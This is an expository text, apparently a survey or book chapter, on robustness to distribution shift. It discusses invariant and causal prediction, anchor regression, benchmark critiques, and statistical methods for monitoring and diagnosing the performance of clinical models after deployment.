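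*Invariant risk minimisation* applies a similar idea to images and text. It learns a transformation of the inputs for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. Subbaswamy and colleagues object that users do not know which changes the resulting model is protected against, and cannot choose a particular one. They suggest reweighting the evaluation data to imitate a change in one mechanism and checking whether the model's probabilities remain accurate.

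Wang and Veitch (2022), in *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning*, find that popular methods for learning invariant representations suit different causal structures, so even someone who has no graph needs some causal knowledge to choose between them.

### The price of stability for bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues measured the trade-off on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals over two years. They predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity, using each season in turn for training and the other three as targets. An invariant-prediction method selected humidity and wind speed as stable inputs. They then trained one random forest on all four inputs and another on these two.

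| Mean squared error | All inputs | Stable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, range | 105 | 35 |

The model with all inputs was more accurate than the one with only the stable inputs, both in the training season and on average in the other seasons, but its error varied three times as much between target seasons. A company that wants good forecasts in a typical season would prefer all the inputs, while one that could not withstand a very bad season might prefer only the stable ones.

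This comparison may favour the stable model, because the researchers used held-out data from all four seasons to choose its inputs. A developer preparing for an unseen environment would not have data from it. Four seasons are also a small sample of environments.

In a linear simulation, the same researchers examined how much environments must vary before a stable model predicts better on average. The unstable arrow had a coefficient of 5 in training, and they drew its value in new environments from a normal distribution centred on 5. The model with the unstable input had the lower average error when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its maximum error was higher at every standard deviation they tried.

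One proposal is to start from a stable model and add unstable inputs one at a time, as long as each addition lowers the average error across simulated environments. Averaging requires a probability for each possible environment, which is usually harder to justify than a limit on how much a mechanism can change.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, argue that complete invariance is too conservative because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. Their method is a compromise for linear models. It uses an *anchor* A, a recorded variable that affects the data but that no other variable in the system affects, such as the hospital or the time period. The coefficients b minimise

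E[((1 − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²]

Here P_A(Y − Xb) is the part of the prediction error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, this part is the average error at each hospital. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

For example, suppose an outcome Y equals the level H of some substance in the blood, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Two equally large hospitals measure it, but one machine reads 1 unit too high and the other 1 unit too low. The reading X is therefore H + 1 or H − 1. For the prediction bX, the quantity to minimise is

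(1 − b)² + γb²

and the best coefficient is b = 1/(1 + γ). If the machine at a new hospital is wrong by v units, the risk is (1 − b)² + b²v². The quantity that anchor regression minimises is therefore the worst-case risk over all machines that are wrong by at most √γ units. Setting γ = 9 covers errors up to three times as large as those in training.

| Model | Off by 1 unit | Off by 3 units | Off by 10 units |
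|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, b = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 9, b = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Complete invariance, b = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A completely invariant model ignores the reading, because the reading does not cause the outcome. Ignoring it is the safest choice if a machine could be wrong by 10 units, but wastes a useful measurement if all machines are about as accurate as those in training.

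The anchor determines which shifts the method protects against. If the hospitals differ only in how their machines read, a large γ does not protect against other changes, such as a change in how doctors prescribe.

As γ increases, the anchor regression coefficients approach the causal ones if the anchor affects Y only through X and meets the other conditions for an instrumental variable. If these conditions fail, the coefficients may not converge to the causal ones. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the anchor is the training environment and anchor regression does not reach the causal coefficients however large γ becomes. Anchor regression can still give robust predictions in such cases, but its coefficients should not be read as causal effects.

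Subbaswamy and colleagues compared anchor regression with the surgery estimator, invariant selection of inputs and ordinary least squares on the bike-rental data. They ran eight tests, each training on three seasons of one year and predicting the fourth. The averages below weight the tests equally.

| Method | Average squared error | Highest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 33.9 | 47.7 |
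| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Invariant selection | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Surgery estimator | 34.7 | 54.8 |

Anchor regression never had a higher error than least squares, but it reduced the error by at most 1.0. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of the four methods in three tests, but it also had the highest error recorded in any test. Its graph assumed that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind speed changed with the season. The poor result in one season could mean that the graph was wrong, or that the shift was too small to justify discarding so much information.

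Subbaswamy and colleagues still prefer the surgery estimator for safety-critical uses, because anchor regression requires the developer to choose the largest shift to protect against. That choice is hard when nobody has seen the new site. If hospitals' machines have so far been wrong by about 1 unit, the developer could ask the engineers whether an error of 3 units is plausible, and set γ to 9 if it is.

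## Do causal features hold up better on real data?

On the bike-rental data, the error of the model with only stable inputs varied less across seasons than that of the model with all inputs, but it was higher on average. If this is typical, a developer who keeps only the causes of the outcome gives up average accuracy to guard against shifts that rarely happen.

The usual argument for keeping only causes is about the worst case. If the inputs include every direct cause of Y, and a shift can change the inputs in any way but leaves the mechanism of Y unchanged, then a model that has learned that mechanism has the lowest worst-case risk. Another model could still be more accurate at every site where people use it.

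### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a broader result about what an agent must know to be robust. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, which in a prediction task is minus the loss. The agent knows how the environment has shifted but cannot retrain. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable after the shift.

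The shifts are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), regardless of the other variables. For example, an intervention might set a variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap the two values of a yes-or-no variable. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all tasks that meet their assumptions, the optimal decisions under every such mixture determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may lack some weak arrows. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with the correct causal model can work out the best decisions under these shifts.

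The binary variables X and Y from earlier take each value equally often and agree 90% of the time. An agent predicts Y from X and learns that an intervention has swapped the values of X. It should still predict that Y equals X if X causes Y, but should predict the opposite of X if Y causes X. The agent must therefore know the causal direction to choose between these predictions.

The probabilities can also be inferred from the agent's choices under mixtures. Suppose an intervention sets X to 1 and Y to 0 with probability p, and otherwise nothing changes. When the agent sees X = 1, it should switch from predicting Y = 1 to predicting Y = 0 once p exceeds 2/7. If X and Y had agreed only 80% of the time, the threshold would be 3/13.

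The theorem does not imply that a model should use only causes as inputs. When Y causes X, the agent's best prediction depends on X, an effect of Y. The agent can use X safely because it knows how X arises and what has changed. A fixed classifier at an unfamiliar hospital has no information about what has changed.

The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment. A model that only has to work at a few similar hospitals may not need anything close to a causal model. The result does not cover decisions that affect the environment, such as treatments, and it assumes nothing about shifts that are hard to express as interventions, such as selection into the data.

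### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared sets of features on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In the diabetes task, for instance, the domains were racial groups.

They classified the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

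- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome even if it may also affect them. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
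- *Anti-causal* features are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure caused by diabetes.

The sets differed greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted trees and neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, to within the error bars. Models trained on the arguably causal features were at least as good as those trained on only the causal ones. In seven tasks, models trained on only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

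Accuracy varied less for diabetes than for income. For diabetes, it ranged from about 87.2% to 87.8% inside the training domain and from about 82.5% to 83.5% outside it, including the results of a model that gives everyone the same prediction. For income, it ranged from roughly 70% to 80% inside and 60% to 80% outside. The main findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

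Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features. Hospital mortality was the only task where it was smaller with causal features, but that model predicted the majority outcome for everyone, so it could not tell patients apart.

In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy outside the training domain. Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data seldom found any, and one classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

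Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, though they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They also conclude that proponents of causal methods should provide real datasets where those methods succeed.

They also suggest why using all features works so well. They argue that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate classifier in one is also the most accurate in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome. For example, if doctors at the laboratory-test clinic tested 36% of patients regardless of disease, the new population would be a positive reweighting of the original one, but the original model would no longer be the most accurate.

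### The dispute over the labels

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the comparison did not test the theory. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all features (income, public health coverage and voting), many features labelled causal had some of the largest changes in their relationship with the outcome. Place of birth and race in the income task are examples. Many of the non-causal features had little or no change. They infer that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders.

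The same pattern can arise with correct labels and no confounding. Suppose a disease affects 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers among 50-year-olds in every state. If 20% of 50-year-olds smoke in one state and 60% in another, the risk at age 50 is 14% in the first state and 22% in the second. Age and smoking can both cause the disease, with the same effects in both states, and the relationship between age and disease will still differ. In theory, P(Y | all direct causes) should be stable, but the outcome's relationship with each cause separately can change.

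Nastl and Hardt's robustness checks are also evidence that mislabelling isn't the full explanation. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. If wrong labels were the only problem, some other selection should have beaten the full set of features. None did significantly, apart from a few in one education task. The random-subset check is strong for childhood lead exposure, where seven features have only 127 non-empty subsets, but it covers almost none of the possible subsets of the 7,491 features for hospital mortality.

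Unmeasured causes are a more convincing explanation. The five recorded causes of hospital mortality are unlikely to include every direct cause, and relabelling the features cannot add the missing ones. If this explanation is right, the theorem's conditions were not met, so the results do not refute the theory. A developer with the same data would still have done better to use all the features.

The education task, ASSISTments, is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the feature that records which skill the question tests improved accuracy outside the training domain, although the skill clearly affects the answer. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this. They note that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be universal, citing smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

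People also mean different things by causal selection. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) says that selecting causally related predictors makes clinical models more general, partly by making them simpler. One strategy it describes keeps only the causes of the outcome. Another keeps the outcome's *Markov blanket*, the set of variables that makes all others irrelevant to predicting it. It contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. At the laboratory-test clinic, the Markov blanket of disease consists of the test order and the test result, so the second strategy would keep both inputs that make the model vulnerable.

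### How strong the shift has to be

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when it helps to drop features. The outcome is

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of other features and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, a linear model with all the features did better than one that used only x. When s became −1, the model with only x did better.

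A short calculation gives the point where the ranking changes. If all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared entries of b, the squared-error risks are

- 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖² with all the features;
- 1 + s²‖b‖² with x alone.

The model with x alone is better only when s is below 1/2, meaning the association with r has lost more than half its strength. At s = 0.8, using all the features adds 0.04‖b‖² to the risk, while using x alone adds 0.64‖b‖².

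In this equation, r directly affects y, so it behaves like a set of causes whose effects change. The simulation so far shows the advantage of stable inputs over unstable ones, whether or not the inputs are causes. Nastl and Hardt also found that the strength of the shift matters. In their own simulations, causal features had the best accuracy outside the training domain only after a strong shift.

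Intensive-care data also suggest that the strength of the shift matters. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses data on 400,000 patients from nine databases to test anchor regression, which penalises errors that differ systematically between sites, and *anchor boosting*, a version based on decision trees. The penalty improved performance on databases outside the training data, particularly the most dissimilar ones.

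This supports limiting a model's reliance on unstable associations more than it supports deleting non-causal features, because anchor regression can keep every input and only adjusts the coefficients. The methods also appeared to work when the data violated some of their assumptions, including that no other variable affects the anchor.

The benefit of external data depended on how much data the target hospital had. With little or no local data, using the external model unchanged worked best. With more, refitting that model to local patients worked better, and with enough local data the external data added nothing. A developer with many local records may therefore have little need for a model that is robust to every possible site.

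### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training also did well on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing methods that aim to work in new domains. On these datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best of those methods.

On many such benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line* and often take it as a sign that spurious features rarely do harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern comes from the choice of benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features and show that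 accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states one such condition in words. The association between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

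In the coloured-digit task described earlier, a model that used only shape was right about 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour is right whenever colour agrees with the label. If agreement falls from 90% to 80%, the colour model would still score higher on the benchmark, despite relying on a shortcut. The shift reveals the colour model's weakness only if agreement drops below 75%.

Most of the leading benchmark datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined still displayed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit used image datasets from two collections, DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million public comments from news sites.

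The article gives a medical example of a failure such benchmarks can miss. Researchers trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung, but many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube could miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Whether a benchmark is suitable depends on its purpose. A dataset where the agreement between colour and label falls from 90% to 80% is a poor test of reliance on colour, but it is a fair guide to ordinary performance if most real shifts are that mild. Choosing only datasets with reversed associations would favour robust methods, and choosing only mild shifts favours ordinary training. The audit shows that success on most of these benchmarks is weak evidence of safety under a severe shift, but not how often severe shifts occur.

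A benchmark that doesn't show accuracy on the line isn't necessarily a good one either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can make accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. A benchmark could therefore break the pattern because of noise, even if no spurious association reverses.

More recent work suggests that the type of spurious feature also matters. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), robust methods tend to do well when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as with coloured digits, but the subtler shifts in collections like DomainBed can break the conditions these methods need. Even on coloured digits, the advantage of invariant risk minimisation over ordinary training mostly disappeared with more data. Accuracy on shifted data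 was 72% versus 69% with 500 training images, and 91% versus 90% with 2,000.

### Averages and rare failures

Averaging results across a benchmark can hide the harmful shifts it contains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a text-classification experiment in which a cue about actors was associated with the label in training. The test data included texts without this misleading association, texts where the cue agreed with the label, and texts where it contradicted the label.

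| Test texts | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading association | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Cue agrees with the label | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Cue contradicts the label | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.734 | 0.704 |

Ordinary training is more accurate on average but almost ten percentage points less accurate when the cue contradicts the label. In a mixture of texts where the cue agrees with or contradicts the label, ordinary training is more accurate overall if the cue agrees in at least about 40% of them.

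Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for this problem in widely used benchmarks using OODSelect, their method for finding groups of test examples where accuracy on the line fails. They found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models that were more accurate on the original data were less accurate on the shifted data. The examples within a group also had recognisable features in common, which matters because a search designed to find such groups will find some by chance.

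A method can be worthwhile without improving average performance across domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a causally motivated method that was competitive with others on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain.

Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks are too few to rule out rare shifts severe enough to make causal features the better choice. Suppose such shifts occur in 5% of deployments. If the tasks were independent random draws from real deployments, the chance of seeing no such shift in 16 tasks would be 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%. Even if the rate were 17%, the chance would be about one in twenty.

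Whether such a rate matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a model using all the features is two percentage points more accurate than one using only causal features in ordinary deployments, but 20 points less accurate in a severe shift, its average accuracy is higher as long as severe shifts happen in fewer than one deployment in eleven. If one failure could mean many missed diagnoses, average accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing between the models.

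Overall, the evidence favours keeping all informative features when a developer expects ordinary differences between sites. It supports this much less when the developer has a specific reason to expect an association to reverse. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful.

### Different shifts with the same inputs

Data from the new site may not show whether to keep a feature, even if the shift is large. In simulations, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compares shifts in an unrecorded variable C₁ with shifts in a recorded, non-causal feature X. The recorded inputs have the same distribution in both cases, but keeping X gives lower error when C₁ shifts, while dropping it gives lower error when X itself shifts a lot.

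Suppose an outcome Y equals the unrecorded severity of an illness, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A laboratory reading X equals severity plus independent noise with variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X is 0.5X. At a new hospital, the average reading is 2 units higher, either because the patients are sicker or because the machine reads too high.

| Squared-error risk | Use X | Ignore X |
|---|---|---|
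| Original hospital | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patients are 2 units sicker | 1.5 | 5 |
| Machine reads 2 units too high | 1.5 | 1 |

The readings have identical distributions in the last two rows, so no method that uses only the readings can choose correctly in both cases. The paper's method, which chooses features based on the distribution of the inputs, had an error between those of the two fixed choices. At a real hospital, staff could find out which case applies by testing the machine on a sample with a known value.

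## How do these forecasts guide monitoring and the diagnosis of later failures?

A causal graph with shift nodes lists the mechanisms that could change, and estimates of the harm from each shift rank them by priority. To turn this list into a monitoring plan, the developer also needs a measurable quantity for each mechanism. For example, staff can check a laboratory machine against a sample with a known value, but they will only do so if someone has recognized that the machine could change.

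The accuracy formula directly gives the monitoring priorities for the laboratory-test clinic. Each effect below comes from changing one quantity and leaving the others at their original values.

| Mechanism | Quantity to track | Needs final diagnoses? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordering for the sick | Testing rate among patients later found to be sick | Yes | Falls 4.7 points for each 10-point drop |
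| Test ordering for the healthy | Testing rate among patients later found to be healthy | Yes | Falls 3.5 points for each 10-point rise |
| Prevalence | Share of patients found to be sick | Yes | Rises 1.3 points for each 10-point drop |
| Behaviour of the test | Reading on a control sample | No | Falls 5.4 points if results become pure noise |

### What unlabelled records can show

Final diagnoses may take weeks to arrive, but the clinic knows at once how many tests doctors order and what the results are. The testing rate alone can mislead, since it was the same 36% at the clinic where disease had become rarer and at the one where doctors ignored disease when ordering. The average test result separates the two. If a share s of tested patients is sick, the average result is

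0.5s − 0.5(1 − s) = s − 0.5

This is 0.23 at the original clinic, −0.10 where disease is rarer, and 0 where doctors ignore it. A few hundred results are enough to detect a fall from 0.23 to 0, but a machine that read 0.23 too low would produce the same fall.

Even a correct reading of these figures doesn't give the model's accuracy. Where doctors ignore disease, the unlabelled records imply that 18% of all patients are sick and tested and 18% are healthy and tested. They don't show how many of the untested 64% are sick, so accuracy could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.86. To find out, the clinic would have to diagnose a random sample of untested patients. Hospitals often lack these diagnoses. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a long-standing form of the problem, *verification bias*, in which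 a test result affects whether the patient gets a definitive assessment such as a biopsy.

With images or text, a monitoring team can run a statistical test of whether new inputs come from the same distribution as old ones. In the *Failing Loudly* experiments, the best detector compressed the inputs with a pre-trained classifier before comparing the two samples. A team can also use a causal graph to choose a more specific feature to track. Butler and colleagues' graph for melanoma detection has a node for skin markings, separate from the appearance of the skin, so a clinic could track the share of photographs that contain ink.

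No test on the inputs will detect a new definition of the outcome, because the inputs stay the same, so someone has to track changes in guidelines and diagnosis codes.

### Conditions of use

The same calculations can produce a rule about where not to use the model. Suppose a clinic needs an accuracy of at least 0.6 and half of its patients are sick. If q₁ and q₀ are the testing rates for sick and healthy patients, the accuracy formula requires

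q₁ ≥ 0.21 + 0.74q₀

A site that tests 36% of its healthy patients must therefore test at least 48% of its sick ones. If 80% of its patients were sick, that minimum would rise to 60%. A new site can check its past records to see whether it meets its minimum before switching the model on.

Other conditions concern when staff run the model. Feng and colleagues note that staff might run a model for hospital inpatients too early in a stay, or during an outpatient visit. They also warn that doctors may use a model only for their harder cases, so its recorded performance would describe those cases rather than all patients.

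### When the model changes its own data

Clinicians use a risk model to change what happens to patients, so deploying it is a dataset shift. Researchers call this *performativity*. Feng and colleagues study it with a model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital. After seeing the prediction, the clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment within days or discharges the patient without one.

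Let X be the patient's characteristics, F the prediction, A the follow-up appointment and Y readmission. The main path is X → F → A → Y, and X also affects A and Y directly. Another variable, Z, affects A and represents influences on the clinician other than the patient, such as the model's recent performance. Turning the model on changes how A is determined. The risk for a given patient with a given follow-up, P(Y | X, A), stays the same, but P(Y | X) changes because it averages over a different mix of follow-ups.

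Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without a follow-up appointment, and an appointment halves the risk. If all 100 get one, 20 are readmitted. The model's *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although its predictions of what would happen without follow-up are as accurate as before. If the hospital retrained the model on these records and flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would stop flagging this group, the appointments would stop, and 40 patients would be readmitted. The asthma rule for pneumonia had the same flaw, except that here the model's own alerts create the misleading records.

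Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Feng and colleagues note that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient the model previously rated high-risk. This adds a direct arrow from the model's output (F) to readmission (Y), and adjusting for follow-up appointments doesn't remove that effect.

### Six ways to monitor the readmission model

To separate the model's performance from its effects, Feng and colleagues monitor what would happen to patients under a specified treatment. They compare three criteria:

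- the average positive and negative predictive values stay above set thresholds, where the negative value is the share of patients predicted not to return who indeed don't;
- these values stay above thresholds in each of several chosen subgroups;
- no group of patients has predicted risks that are more extreme than their true risks, beyond a small tolerance.

Each of the three criteria can use records in which clinicians choose the follow-up or records in which the hospital randomises it with known probabilities, which gives six designs.

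The criteria based on predictive values need weights. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are frail and have a 60% risk of readmission without follow-up, while the other 50 have a 20% risk. Clinicians schedule appointments for 90% of the frail patients and half of the others. Among the 30 patients without an appointment, 3 frail patients and 5 others are readmitted, a rate of 27%. Dividing each group's readmissions by its chance of going without an appointment gives 3/0.1 + 5/0.5 = 40, the number of readmissions expected if none of the 100 had follow-up. If clinicians gave every frail patient an appointment, there would be no untreated frail patients to weight. Weighting therefore requires *positivity*, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of either treatment. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then have more reason to follow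 it.

The over-confidence criterion needs no weights. It compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient actually received.

| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions if follow-up is randomised | Assumptions if clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values, overall or by subgroup | Positivity | Positivity, and no unrecorded common cause of follow-up and readmission |
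| Over-confident predictions | None | No unrecorded common cause of follow-up and readmission |

If clinicians choose, the designs based on predictive values also need a preliminary period for the hospital to learn how clinicians respond to the model.

All six designs raise an alarm with a *CUSUM chart*, which adds up small deviations over time. With a threshold of 0.38 for the positive predictive value, each flagged patient adds 0.38 if they don't return and subtracts 0.62 if they do, after any weighting. While the true value is 0.40, the total falls by 0.02 per patient on average. If the true value drops to 0.30, the total rises by 0.08 per patient on average. The chart uses the highest total over all possible starting points, so a long period of good performance doesn't cancel out a recent decline.

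Feng and colleagues tested the designs in 12 simulated settings, with a sudden shift after 500 patients and limits meant to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 patients. They also tried an unadjusted chart that ignored the model's effect on treatment. This chart was among the slowest in some settings but the fastest when the shift affected everyone, partly because the apparent predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. Of the designs that adjusted for the effect, those that checked for over-confidence were consistently the most likely to detect the shift. Randomising follow-up sped up detection only when the shift affected patients who had appointments, since clinicians seldom scheduled appointments without randomisation, and it slowed detection when the shift affected patients without appointments.

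They conclude that checking for over-confidence in ordinary clinical records is a reasonable choice for this model, though it may need recalibrating first, because an alarm could otherwise reflect errors the model had from the start. The simulation favoured this design because every simulated shift moved risks from the extremes towards the middle, which is the error the criterion detects. Follow-up also depended only on the model's predictions, so there were no unrecorded common causes. In a real hospital, clinicians respond to how ill a patient looks, and a monitoring chart cannot verify that the records capture this.

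Other methods try to detect feedback directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, lists one called CB-PDD, which tests whether the model or something external caused a change in a data stream.

### Changed inputs or changed outcomes

An alarm shows that performance has fallen but not why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites Epic's sepsis model, which is used at hundreds of American hospitals. An outside evaluation found that the model performed substantially worse than Epic claimed. The paper's method splits such a gap into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the outcomes given the inputs.

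The difficulty is that P(Y | X) can only be compared for inputs that occur at both sites. Cai and colleagues therefore define a *shared distribution* S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common at both. Let R(x) be the model's average loss for input x under the training distribution P, and R′(x) its average loss under the new distribution P′. The increase in risk is the sum of three terms:

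1. E_S[R] − E_P[R], from inputs that the model always found hard and that have become more frequent;
2. E_S[R′ − R], from a change in P(Y | X);
3. E_P′[R′] − E_S[R′], from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

The analyst estimates them by training a classifier to tell the two sites' records apart and giving more weight to the records that are hard to classify. This requires some labelled data from the new site, but far less than training a new model would.

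Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, and deliberately left out education. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method assigned 0.8 percentage points of the drop to the first term, 6.3 to the second and 1.4 to the third, with a standard error of about one point for the second. An analyst who saw this result might look for a missing variable. When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

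A model trained only on people aged 25 or under dropped 17 points in the general population. Almost all of that drop came from the third term, so the remedy was to collect data on older people.

Splitting the performance loss by cause can also show why a remedy failed. Using satellite images, Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to produce features with the same distribution in old and new images. The method reduced the loss due to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss due to a changed relationship between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total hardly changed.

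### Sharing the loss between mechanisms

A hospital will often want to divide the loss further among the mechanisms in its graph. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) do this for a known graph with no unobserved variables. They switch mechanisms from their old form to their new one in every combination and estimate the model's risk for each one by reweighting the old records.

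The order of switching matters. At the laboratory-test clinic, a rise in prevalence to 80% and a fall in testing together reduced accuracy by 19.1 percentage points. The share that belongs to each mechanism depends on which one changes first:

| Points of accuracy lost | Due to prevalence | Due to test ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence changes first | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Test ordering changes first | 13.5 | 5.6 |
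| Average | 8.7 | 10.4 |

The average over all orders is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The shares add up to the total, and a mechanism that has not changed, such as the behaviour of the test here, gets a share of zero. A mechanism's share can differ from the amount that repairing it would recover. At this clinic, the change in ordering habits has a share of 10.4 points, but restoring the old habits would recover 15.2.

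The share of a loss increase attributed to each mechanism also depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues describe two processes, one where X causes Y and one where Y causes X, in which a shift in the mean of the cause raises a model's loss by the same amount. The increase is attributed to the mechanism of X in the first process and to the mechanism of Y in the second.

Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the Midwest and applied to four in the South. To create a clear shift, they removed many older patients from the training data. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 higher in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the distribution of age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the gap by 36.6% and worked better than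 retraining on the merged data or on the Southern data alone, which covered only 250 patients.

This is a reasonable check that the method can find a cause researchers have planted. It is weaker evidence about failures in live use, where nobody knows the true cause and the graph may be wrong.

### Diagnosis without a full graph

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) requires less causal knowledge. The analyst only sorts the variables into baseline characteristics such as demographics, later ones such as diagnosis codes, and the outcome. The method first divides the performance loss among these three groups. It then scores individual variables within the second and third groups by how well a shift in that variable alone would explain where performance changed. If a few diagnosis codes account for most of the loss, the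 hospital can check whether its patients have different illnesses or staff record the same illnesses differently. The first may call for retraining the model, and the second for a change in record-keeping.

Some causal assumptions remain. To define a shift in one diagnosis code alone, the method supposes that the other codes are downstream of it.

An average can also hide the worst-affected patients. If accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, the cause could be a 20-point drop among a tenth of the patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method, SHIFT, that first tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount in any subgroup above a minimum size. If it has, SHIFT tests whether a shift in a few variables would explain the drop, and keeps every explanation that its tests don't reject. With little data, the tests can easily fail to reject a wrong explanation,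 so a person still has to check which of the remaining ones is correct.

### Regulation and reporting

Five of the ten researchers who compared the monitoring designs for the readmission model work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the paper does not speak for the agency. The team writes that regulators already recognise the importance of monitoring, and cites principles for medical devices that the FDA and Health Canada published in 2021. But they criticise earlier discussions for being vague about which quantity to monitor and how to choose it. They want users to receive documentation of a monitoring system's expected performance, which would include how quickly it detects a given shift.

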